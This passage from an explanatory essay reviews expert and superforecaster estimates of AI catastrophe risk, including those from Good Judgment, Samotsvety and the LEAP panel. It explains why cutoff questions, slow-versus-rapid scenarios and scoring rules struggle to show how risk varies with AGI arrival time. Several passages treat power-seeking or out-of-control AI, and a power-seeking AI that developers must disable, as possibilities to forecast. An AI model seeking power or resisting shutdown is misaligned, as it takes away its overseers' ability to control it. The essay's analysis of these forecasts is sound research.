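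The 23 specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% assuming AGI and 3% assuming transformative AI. One possible reason is that the definition of transformative AI requires at least one year of record economic growth. An AI that killed everyone soon after it appeared might never produce that growth, so the assumption excludes some of the worst cases. But with so few specialists, a few different answers could have moved the median that much, and none of the specialists explained the difference in the published results.

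### Good Judgment's superforecasters and Samotsvety

The Future Fund also prompted a project at Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the method. Superforecasters first reviewed Carlsmith's report separately, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where others joined them. They could revise their answers one last time in May 2023, and the published figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

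The panel gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. It gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

The same panel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 1%. This can be consistent with its other answers. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows by 2200, and more than half of that risk could fall after 2070. The panel's answers on the six premises of the argument in Carlsmith's report are harder to reconcile with these figures, because multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the panel's direct estimate. Medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the whole, but a fivefold gap shows how much the form of a question can matter when the risks are small.

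The panel also thought AGI was far more likely to arrive by 2070 than the tournament's superforecasters did (40% against 13%). The panel's 6% isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 3% for extinction by 2200, because Good Judgment's question included ruined futures in which people survive but excluded disasters not caused by loss of control.

Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped found, answered the Future Fund's questions in 2022. Its 11 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 38% for an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, and individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. They counted any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including those in which people stay in control of the AI, and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Most of them had read Carlsmith's report, and about five had some expertise in AI.

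To combine the answers, Lifland removed the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. This average is more sensitive than an ordinary one to how close answers are to 0% or 100%, and removing those two limits that effect. Lifland also worried that the group's ties to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, might have raised the figure. Five members had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group, and their combined estimate was 23%. Removing the highest and lowest of their answers leaves only three, so the 15-point difference is weak evidence of how much those ties mattered.

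### Why one cutoff can't reveal a curve

None of these answers shows whether the respondents thought early arrival more dangerous than late arrival. An answer to a cutoff question is an average of the risks for every arrival date before the cutoff, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each date is:

P(C | AGI by 2070) = Σ wᵢ × P(C | Aᵢ), where wᵢ = P(Aᵢ) / P(AGI by 2070)

The sum covers only periods before 2070. Dividing by P(AGI by 2070) rescales the forecaster's probabilities of arrival in those periods so that they add up to 100%, because the question assumes AGI arrives by 2070.

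Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about when AGI will arrive but agree about how dangerous it would be at each date. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it arrives before 2030, 30% if it arrives in the 2030s, and 15% if it arrives between 2040 and 2070.

| AGI arrives | Risk, according to both | Ana's weight | Ana's contribution | Ben's weight | Ben's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
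| 2030s | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 40% | 12% |
| 2040 to 2070 | 15% | 5% | 0.75% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Answer to the cutoff question | | 100% | 45.25% | 100% | 24.5% |

When asked for the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, Ana answers about 45% and Ben about 25%. A reader who saw only these answers would probably conclude that Ana thinks AGI is much more dangerous than Ben does.

Two forecasters can also give the same answer when one's risk rises with later arrival and the other's falls, as they can with an overall risk estimate. Carla has the same timeline as Ben, but puts the risk at 10% for arrival before 2030, 20% for the 2030s and 31% for 2040 to 2070. Her answer is also 24.5%, although her risk triples from the first period to the last, while Ben's falls by more than two thirds.

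The 2022 poll shows the same problem with real estimates. From the first arrival period to the fourth, Lifland's risk estimates fell by 15 percentage points and the poll's medians fell by 41. Yet when both are weighted by Lifland's arrival probabilities, Lifland's estimates imply about a 54% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2060, and the poll's medians imply about 59%. If the poll had asked only about arrival by 2060, its results would not have shown that the medians fell nearly three times as steeply as Lifland's estimates.

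Changes in the answers over time are just as hard to interpret. If AGI has not arrived by 2030 and Ben keeps the rest of his forecast, his answer falls to about 22% because the earliest and most dangerous period drops out, even though he has not changed his mind about how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived at any given date.

Forecasters differ in how they weight the years before 2070. Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070, so its answer to a question that assumes AGI by 2070 puts 30% of the weight on arrival by 2043. Beckstead and Samotsvety did not publish a probability of AGI by 2070, but a straight line between their forecasts for earlier and later years gives a rough figure.

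| Forecaster | AGI by 2042 or 2043 | AGI by 2070 | Weight on the earlier years | Risk if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's panel | 12% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| Beckstead | 20% | about 39% | about 51% | 15% |
| Samotsvety | 32% | about 52% | about 62% | 38% |

The risk is higher where the weight on early arrival is higher, as it would be if all three agreed on how risk falls with later arrival. But timing alone can't explain differences this large. Good Judgment's panel gave 30% of the weight to arrival before 2043, so its overall risk of 6% means it can have put the risk from arrival in those years at no more than 20%. If Samotsvety had accepted that 20%, its greater weight on the early years would have brought its answer to about 12% at most, not 38%. This calculation treats the years before 2043 as a single period. Most of the gap must come from the different wording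 or from real disagreement about how dangerous AGI is.

The weights can also shift quickly. Hadshar lists January 2023 forecasts in which Samotsvety put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. By then the group had adopted a different definition of AGI, based on whether an AI could pass for a highly capable person in a demanding conversation test. But if its members had answered the 2070 question again using that definition, nearly half the weight would have fallen on the 2020s.

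### What a second cutoff adds

A survey can separate early arrival from late by adding a second cutoff, for example by asking each person for the risk if AGI arrives by 2040 and the risk if it arrives by 2070. The 2070 answer is a weighted average of the 2040 answer and the risk if AGI arrives between the two dates. If the 2040 answer is higher than the 2070 answer, the risk for arrival between the dates must be lower than both, whatever the person's timeline. If the 2040 answer is lower, that risk must be higher than both.

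To find the size of that risk, the survey also needs the person's chances of AGI by each cutoff:

risk for arrival between the cutoffs = (R₂ − w × R₁) / (1 − w)

R₁ is the answer for the earlier cutoff and R₂ the answer for the later one. The weight w is the chance that AGI arrives by the earlier cutoff divided by the chance that it arrives by the later one. If Ben gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2070, w is 0.5. His answers are 34% for the 2040 cutoff and 24.5% for the 2070 cutoff. Half of 34% is 17%, and subtracting that from 24.5% leaves 7.5%. Dividing by the remaining weight, 0.5, gives 15%, his risk if AGI arrives between 2040 and 2070.

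The calculation is much less reliable for Ana. She puts 95% of her weight before 2040, so her two answers are nearly the same, 46.8% and 45.25%. If she rounds them to 47% and 45%, the formula gives 7% for arrival between 2040 and 2070, less than half the true figure of 15%. If she rounds both to 45%, the formula gives 45%, and her steeply falling curve looks flat. Late arrival gets only 5% of her weight, so the formula multiplies any error in her 2070 answer by 20, compared with 2 for Ben.

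An earlier cutoff would work better for Ana. With cutoffs of 2030 and 2070, her rounded answers of 50% and 45% give a risk of 25% for arrival between those dates, close to the true average of about 26%. A survey of people with very different timelines would therefore need several cutoffs, or it could avoid the subtraction by asking about each period directly, as Lifland did.

Both questions in each pair must also treat the closing date the same way. Each person must answer both, because subtracting one group's median from another's could produce a curve that matches nobody's beliefs. The survey after the tournament changed the closing date from 2100 to 2200 but kept the 2070 cutoff throughout, so this method can't recover a curve from its results.

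*Prediction Thread*, an online forum poll, asked for the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe if AGI arrives before 2100, and the chance if it arrives on 1 January 2030. The second answer is for a single arrival date, so it doesn't depend on how likely the forecaster thinks each date is. A forecaster who gives a higher answer to the second question thinks arrival on that date is more dangerous than the average arrival before 2100, but the two answers don't show how the risk changes after that.

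### More recent questions

Newer versions of the cutoff question tend to appear on forecasting sites. Manifold, where people bet with play money, lists a market called "Doom if AGI by 2040?" at 45%. A 2040 cutoff gives much more weight to arrival in the next few years than a 2070 cutoff would. But comparing the 45% with the 2022 answers can't show that risk estimates fall as the assumed arrival date gets later, because different people made the forecasts and "doom" could cover several outcomes.

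On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) instead asked whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the site's forecast is 2%. The window is five years whenever AGI arrives, so a late arrival doesn't look safer just because it leaves less time before a cutoff. But the forecast still averages over all the dates when forecasters think AGI might arrive, and it excludes any extinction that takes longer than five years.

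The 2070 cutoff has also become less useful as expected dates have moved closer. In the survey after the tournament, the median AI specialist thought AGI by 2070 only 20% likely, so assuming it excluded most of the outcomes that person considered possible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's answers imply a chance of about 60% by 2065. The definitions differ, but "AGI by 2070" includes most of the outcomes that someone with the newer forecast considers possible, so their answer is close to their overall risk estimate. A cutoff in the 2030s would now be more informative about early arrival. The Institute's 2026 questions about major risks assume slow or rapid AI progress instead of an arrival date.

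## Questions that assume slow or rapid progress by 2030

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely a global catastrophe caused by AI would be if AI capabilities progressed slowly up to 2030, and how likely if they progressed rapidly. These pace questions specify how capable AI is in 2030, but not when AGI arrives after that or whether it arrives at all.

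The respondents are a broader group than the forum readers who answered Lifland's poll. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They include much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy researchers, who make up about a third of the panel. These groups' forecasts did not differ systematically. The catastrophe estimates discussed here are the panel's medians.

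### The slow and rapid worlds

The panel's first survey, in 2025, described the Institute's slow, moderate and rapid worlds at length. In the slow world, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid world it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shortens the descriptions that Murphy and colleagues reproduce.

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
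|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews, but breakthroughs come almost entirely from people | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
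| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do both in any US home, as fast as most people | Do both in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

An ability counts if some AI system has it, whether or not anyone uses that system. The system must be about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than the professional's salary. Regulation or custom could therefore keep AI out of most workplaces even in a rapid world.

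The real world is unlikely to match one description in every detail, so panellists choose the scenario that fits best overall. "Slow" therefore covers both a world where AI stopped improving in 2025 and one where progress falls just short of moderate. "Rapid" has no upper limit, and covers both superintelligence in 2028 and AI that only just beats the best human workers in late 2030.

### What the experts answered

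These are the experts' median estimates of the risk that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase. Using odds instead of probabilities makes little difference when risks are this small. The odds for 2100 are 5.4 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

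The ratio of 12.5 for 2030 is less reliable than the other two. It would have been 10 if the median expert had answered 0.1% for the slow scenario. The assumption also overlaps with the outcome, because the scenarios describe the world at the end of 2030, when the first forecast closes. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity in 2028 might well stop AI research, and the world in 2030 might then look more like the slow scenario than the rapid one. A forecaster who followed the wording strictly would have to leave some of the worst early disasters out of the rapid scenario.

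In the rapid-progress scenario, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 is twice the estimate for 2050. The experts can't have been thinking only of a sudden disaster soon after AI overtakes people, since nearly all of that risk would fall before 2050.

In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic respondents agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules, much as Lifland had hoped "warning shots" would.

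The experts did think a smaller disaster fairly likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035, or about 16% and 31% overall. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. These forecasts don't assume any particular pace, and rapid progress would presumably bring the first such event forward. But on these figures, AI could well reach the level of the rapid scenario before any disaster of this size prompts new rules.

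The Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. If the slow world's 2% risk from AI is about 30% of its total, that total is nearly 7%. That leaves about five percentage points for all other causes, the same as in the rapid world. Medians don't combine exactly, but this suggests that experts attributed nearly all of the rapid world's extra risk to AI.

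Some of that difference could come from how people decide what AI has caused. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Someone with the first view might count an engineered pandemic as an AI catastrophe in the rapid world, where AI does most biology, but not in the slow one. Relabelling can't explain the whole increase, however, because the total risk also seems to be about twice as high in the rapid world.

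The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later survey, from June and July 2026, that asked questions with the same design. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. But the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050 after rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth might pass 15% at some time before 2050, as the survey after the 2022 tournament required for transformative AI, but many experts seem to imagine AI that surpasses the best human workers without transforming the economy that much. Their 10% risk estimate is therefore not an estimate of the risk from transformative AI as the post-tournament survey defined it.

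### Why fivefold is not the gap between early and late arrival

Rapid progress by 2030 is close to "AGI arrives by 2030", but the two are not equivalent. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, whereas the rapid scenario includes robots that can fix plumbing. The definition also allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, while abilities in the scenarios must cost no more than a professional's salary. Suppose that in 2029 AI could do any desk job at three times the human cost, but robots were still clumsy. AGI would have arrived by the panel's definition, but many panellists might say that progress had been moderate.

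The slow world corresponds to no arrival date at all. AGI might follow in 2035, in 2060 or in 2095, or it might never come, and the estimate for the slow world is an average over all these possibilities:

P(C | slow) = Σ P(Aᵢ | slow) × P(C | Aᵢ and slow)

Here C is a catastrophe by 2100, and the periods Aᵢ include "never". A question with a 2070 cutoff also averages over arrival dates but excludes futures in which AGI never arrives. Including those futures can greatly lower the estimate for slow progress, even for a forecaster who thinks late AGI is just as dangerous as early AGI.

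Three imaginary forecasters each put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. For simplicity, all three believe that only AGI could cause the catastrophe and that rapid progress means AGI by 2030.

| Forecaster | Risk by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance of AGI between 2031 and 2100, if progress is slow | Risk by 2100 if it arrives then | Answer for the slow world |
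|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Emil | 10% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Farah | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Dana, Emil and Farah would all report a fivefold difference in risk between the rapid and slow worlds, even though they disagree about how the timing of AGI affects the danger. Dana thinks the risk is the same whether AGI comes early or late, and the slow world looks safer to her only because she thinks AGI probably won't arrive there this century. Emil thinks early arrival is five times as dangerous as late arrival, while Farah thinks late arrival is twice as dangerous as early.

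The 2030 figures are even less informative about late arrival. A world that still fits the slow description at the end of 2030 almost certainly has no AGI, so the 0.08% can cover only the danger from weaker AI over the next four and a half years. The ratio of 12.5 compares a world with something like AGI to one without it. By 2050 or 2100, AGI may have arrived in the slow world too, which is one reason for the ratio to shrink.

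The panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive suggest which imaginary forecaster the experts most resemble. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the survey a month earlier, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. An expert with Dana's flat curve gives AGI only a 20% chance if progress is slow. To reach 80% overall, that expert could give slow progress at most a 25% chance, even if certain of AGI in every other case. An expert might believe this, but the position seems strained. More probably, the typical expert thinks AGI is fairly likely to come this century even after slow progress, and would be less dangerous if it did.

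The fall is probably smaller than fivefold, though. If the chance of AGI in the slow world is 60%, the 2% estimate implies a risk of 3.3% when AGI arrives late, a third of the 10% for the rapid world. Part of the remaining gap arises because the question closes in 2100. In the rapid world, experts put the risk at 5% by 2050, about 20 years after AI overtakes people. Equally dangerous AGI that arrived in 2080 would also have about 20 years before the question closed, so its risk by 2100 would be nearer 5% than 10%. However, if weaker AI accounts for some of the 2%, late AGI accounts for less of it and would look safer than this calculation suggests.

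The two answers therefore suggest that estimated risk falls as the assumed arrival date gets later, but they don't show how steeply. Arrival in 2035 and arrival in 2055 both fall under the slow scenario, so the answers can't be used to compare them. The rapid scenario may also differ from the slow one in other ways, such as how fiercely companies compete, and respondents may have included those differences in their estimates.

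### The missing probabilities

To turn pace answers into an overall risk, a forecaster needs the probability of each scenario and a risk estimate for the moderate world:

P(C) = P(slow) × P(C | slow) + P(moderate) × P(C | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(C | rapid)

Suppose two people accept the panel's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and both put the risk at 5% if progress is moderate. One thinks slow progress is 50% likely, moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 10%, and gets an overall risk of 4%. The other swaps the probabilities of slow and rapid progress and gets 7.2%. The overall risk also depends on the estimate for moderate progress. With the first person's probabilities, it ranges from 2.8% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress to 6% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress.

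In the panel's first survey, Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. In the version of the paper released on 10 November 2025, they reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

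Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. Another member, titotal, then showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The Institute scores these forecasts by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the expected share of 26%, even though they think rapid progress is only 20% likely. Another expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 25% despite giving rapid progress no chance.

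It's hard to know how many respondents noticed that the question asked for predicted votes rather than ordinary probabilities. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread it. The published averages probably mix the two kinds of answer.

Within weeks of the paper's release, the Institute corrected it to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that it can check a forecast of the panel's vote by polling the panel in December 2030. Ezra Karger, a co-author, told titotal that the error had no large effect on the paper's main results. He may be right, since most of the paper deals with other forecasts, but readers would want the scenario figures to weight the risk estimates. titotal suggested asking for the probability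 directly and adding questions about the vote that the Institute could score.

The panel's later forecasts are another reason not to treat 23% as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. In spring 2026, the median expert's answers implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Rapid progress by 2030 should be less likely than that, unless many panellists would call progress rapid well before AGI arrived. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 23% is an average, which a few very confident experts can pull upwards, while the 20% comes from medians.

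Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was far too ambitious for a minimum. It has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, but the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users tend to expect fast progress, put the median date for a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Respondents who thought even the slow scenario was unlikely had no lower option to choose, and its description may have led them to expect more progress.

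### Which events by 2030 would change a forecast

An earlier study by the Institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), did collect the missing probability. The researchers looked for the events that would most change people's minds about the risk of extinction, rather than choosing a pace of progress in advance. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would substantially shift this estimate and that they thought at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had already happened.

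The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what the extinction risk would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these answers to score each question by how much learning the outcome would be expected to change each superforecaster's estimate of the extinction risk. A question scores poorly if the forecaster thinks the event is almost impossible, even if the event would greatly change their view. The table gives some of the scores as a percentage of the maximum. The last two rows come from a comparison set of ten popular questions on forecasting sites.

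| Event | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people in one country out of ordinary life by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible by 2030 | 1.37% |
| A machine passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | 0.27% |
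| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | 0.14% |

The highest-scoring event with a 2030 deadline was AI systems restricting people's lives, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Its score was about 25 times that of human-machine parity, the item in the table closest to an AGI arrival question. The top of the list also included early signs of progress, such as deep learning revenue and the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens. But general milestones of machine ability mattered much less to these superforecasters than evidence that AI was doing harm.

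The experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, were somewhat more interested than the superforecasters in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had managed to align AI. One of the questions they found most informative was whether an AGI that met several tests of alignment would exist by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence for this difference between the groups weak. They had chosen experts who were highly concerned about AI and superforecasters who were relatively sceptical, so they couldn't tell whether forecasting skill, professional background or prior opinion explained it.

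The study was also very small, and its eight superforecasters made many difficult estimates quickly, so the exact ranking of individual events is not very reliable. On average, though, the interview questions that closed by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones from forecasting sites, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025).

The low score for human-machine parity is consistent with the fivefold difference in the 2026 survey. The superforecasters were judging extinction, which is much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, and they answered about three years earlier. A score also depends on how likely the event seems. Someone who gave rapid progress a 1% chance could believe that it would multiply the risk by five and still expect to learn almost nothing from finding out whether it had happened, because they were already 99% sure that it wouldn't.

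## How answers can be checked when the outcome cannot be scored

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, so anyone could compare their answers with what happened. Nobody can yet do that for an answer such as "20% if AGI arrives in the 2030s", and most such answers will never be checkable this way. Researchers can still check them indirectly, by testing how well forecasters predict one another's answers and whether each forecaster's own estimates are consistent with one another.

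### Why ordinary scoring fails

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a simple example, in which the score equals the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.68 for answering 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.8 for answering 100%. Under a "proper" rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A person who believes the probability is p and answers q expects a score of:

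p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q equals p.

The rule fails for extinction because only survivors receive scores. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% but cares only about the score can ignore the first term, which covers the case in which everyone dies. That leaves 0.7q², which is lowest when q is zero. Shortening the wait doesn't help. On will_aldred's Metaculus question about extinction within five years of AGI, the 2% forecast comes from 142 people. They may well believe it, but the score would have favoured 0% even if they had believed 50%. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave people to give and receive scores.

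Conditional questions have a different weakness, which is that they give forecasters little reason to think hard about unlikely conditions. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. Honest answers still get the best expected score, because the chance of a forecast being voided shrinks its expected score by the same proportion whatever the answer. But a forecaster who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in some period has little reason to work on the question for that period, since by their own estimate there is a 99% chance that the answer will never count.

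Even when an answer can be scored, the result provides little evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives in the 2030s, and another puts it at 60%. AGI then arrives in 2034 and no catastrophe follows. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 40%, so the result favours the first by only 2.25 to 1. It also doesn't show whether AGI would have been safer if it had arrived in 2050.

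Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts with profit instead of a score, but they run into the same problems. A trader who correctly bets on extinction can't collect, and one who correctly bets against it has to wait a long time to be paid. A contract that costs 80 cents today and pays a dollar at the end of 2100 earns about 0.3% a year, even if the dollar is certain. If the market is conditional on AGI arriving by a certain date, the trader may wait decades and then only get the stake back because AGI didn't arrive in time. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price they think is too low or too high.

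*scrooge mcduck's shortform* argues that, for these reasons, the prices of Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity behave like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, calls many of them "mana-weighted polls", since people with more mana, Manifold's play money, have more influence on the price. Many users may still bet sincerely, as they would answer a survey, but the prices then deserve no more trust than a survey's results.

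### The Metaculus question on arrival time

In October 2022, Kokotajlo pointed out the Metaculus question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), which opened on 8 October 2022 and closes on 1 January 2125. Its five periods nearly match those in the forum poll, except that the last one ends in 2099. The figures beside them are 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%.

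These figures appear under the heading "My Prediction", so they may not be the medians of the site's forecasters. On another of the site's questions, Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it happen?* (2019), the community's figures have their own column and the "My Prediction" column is blank. The two figures of 50% could be the starting position of a slider that nobody moved. The other three look more like real answers, but they could be one person's. Without confirmation that the figures come from a group of forecasters, they aren't evidence of what forecasters believe. If they were confirmed as the forecasters' medians, they would form a second falling curve to compare with the forum poll's.

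The closing date could also make risk estimates fall as the assumed arrival date gets later. If the catastrophe has to happen before the question closes, AGI that arrives in 2030 has about 95 years to cause one, while AGI that arrives at the end of 2099 has 25.

The first period ended on 31 December 2024 without AGI, so a forecast of 95% for that period has been neither confirmed nor refuted. If Metaculus treats this question like its conditional pairs, the answers for that period are void and will not be scored. The answers for 2025 to 2029 will also become void if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2029. At most one of a forecaster's five answers can be scored, and the forecaster might have to wait until 2125 for that score.

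### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other forecasts instead of with events, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to another group's median. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If forecasters all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

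Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. All three could answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They would win in each case, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if they know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, the lazy answers can no longer win.

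The method can also reward people for hiding what they believe. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased does best by predicting the biased answer, and one who has found obscure evidence does best by ignoring it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing forecasters with good records to limit bias, and using large teams that share information so that obscure evidence is less likely to be missed. If each of 50 people on a team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

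In June 2021, they tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which resolved within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered the first group prizes for accuracy, the second prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third prizes drawn by lot. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

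This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-range questions. But the superforecasters on the panel were more accurate than any of the three groups on the main measure, so people who tried to match them were trying to match accurate forecasts. For AI catastrophe, nobody knows which group's forecasts would be accurate enough to use this way.

The 2022 persuasion tournament used a variant of the method for questions about years after 2030. As Hadshar describes it, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and their scores depended on those predictions. Participants could therefore give an unusual forecast without losing points, but the scoring didn't directly reward them for an accurate one.

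The participants who were best at predicting others tended to give lower estimates of risk.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts, AI extinction | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting other people's answers are also good at predicting distant events, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar mentions evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but the link may not hold for long-range ones. The top fifth of experts also consisted of only five people.

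There are other explanations for the pattern. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Most of those who answered the AI risk questions were superforecasters with low estimates, so this tendency alone would have given sceptics good scores and worried people bad ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI did overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, though their own views about AI could still be right.

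Some of the tournament's short-range questions have now resolved, which allows a more direct check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts had similar accuracy overall, but AI progress surprised the superforecasters more. On average, they had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, while the experts had given 24.6%. So far, people with low risk estimates have not been more accurate about real events, although they have been better at predicting other forecasters' estimates. More questions resolve in 2030.

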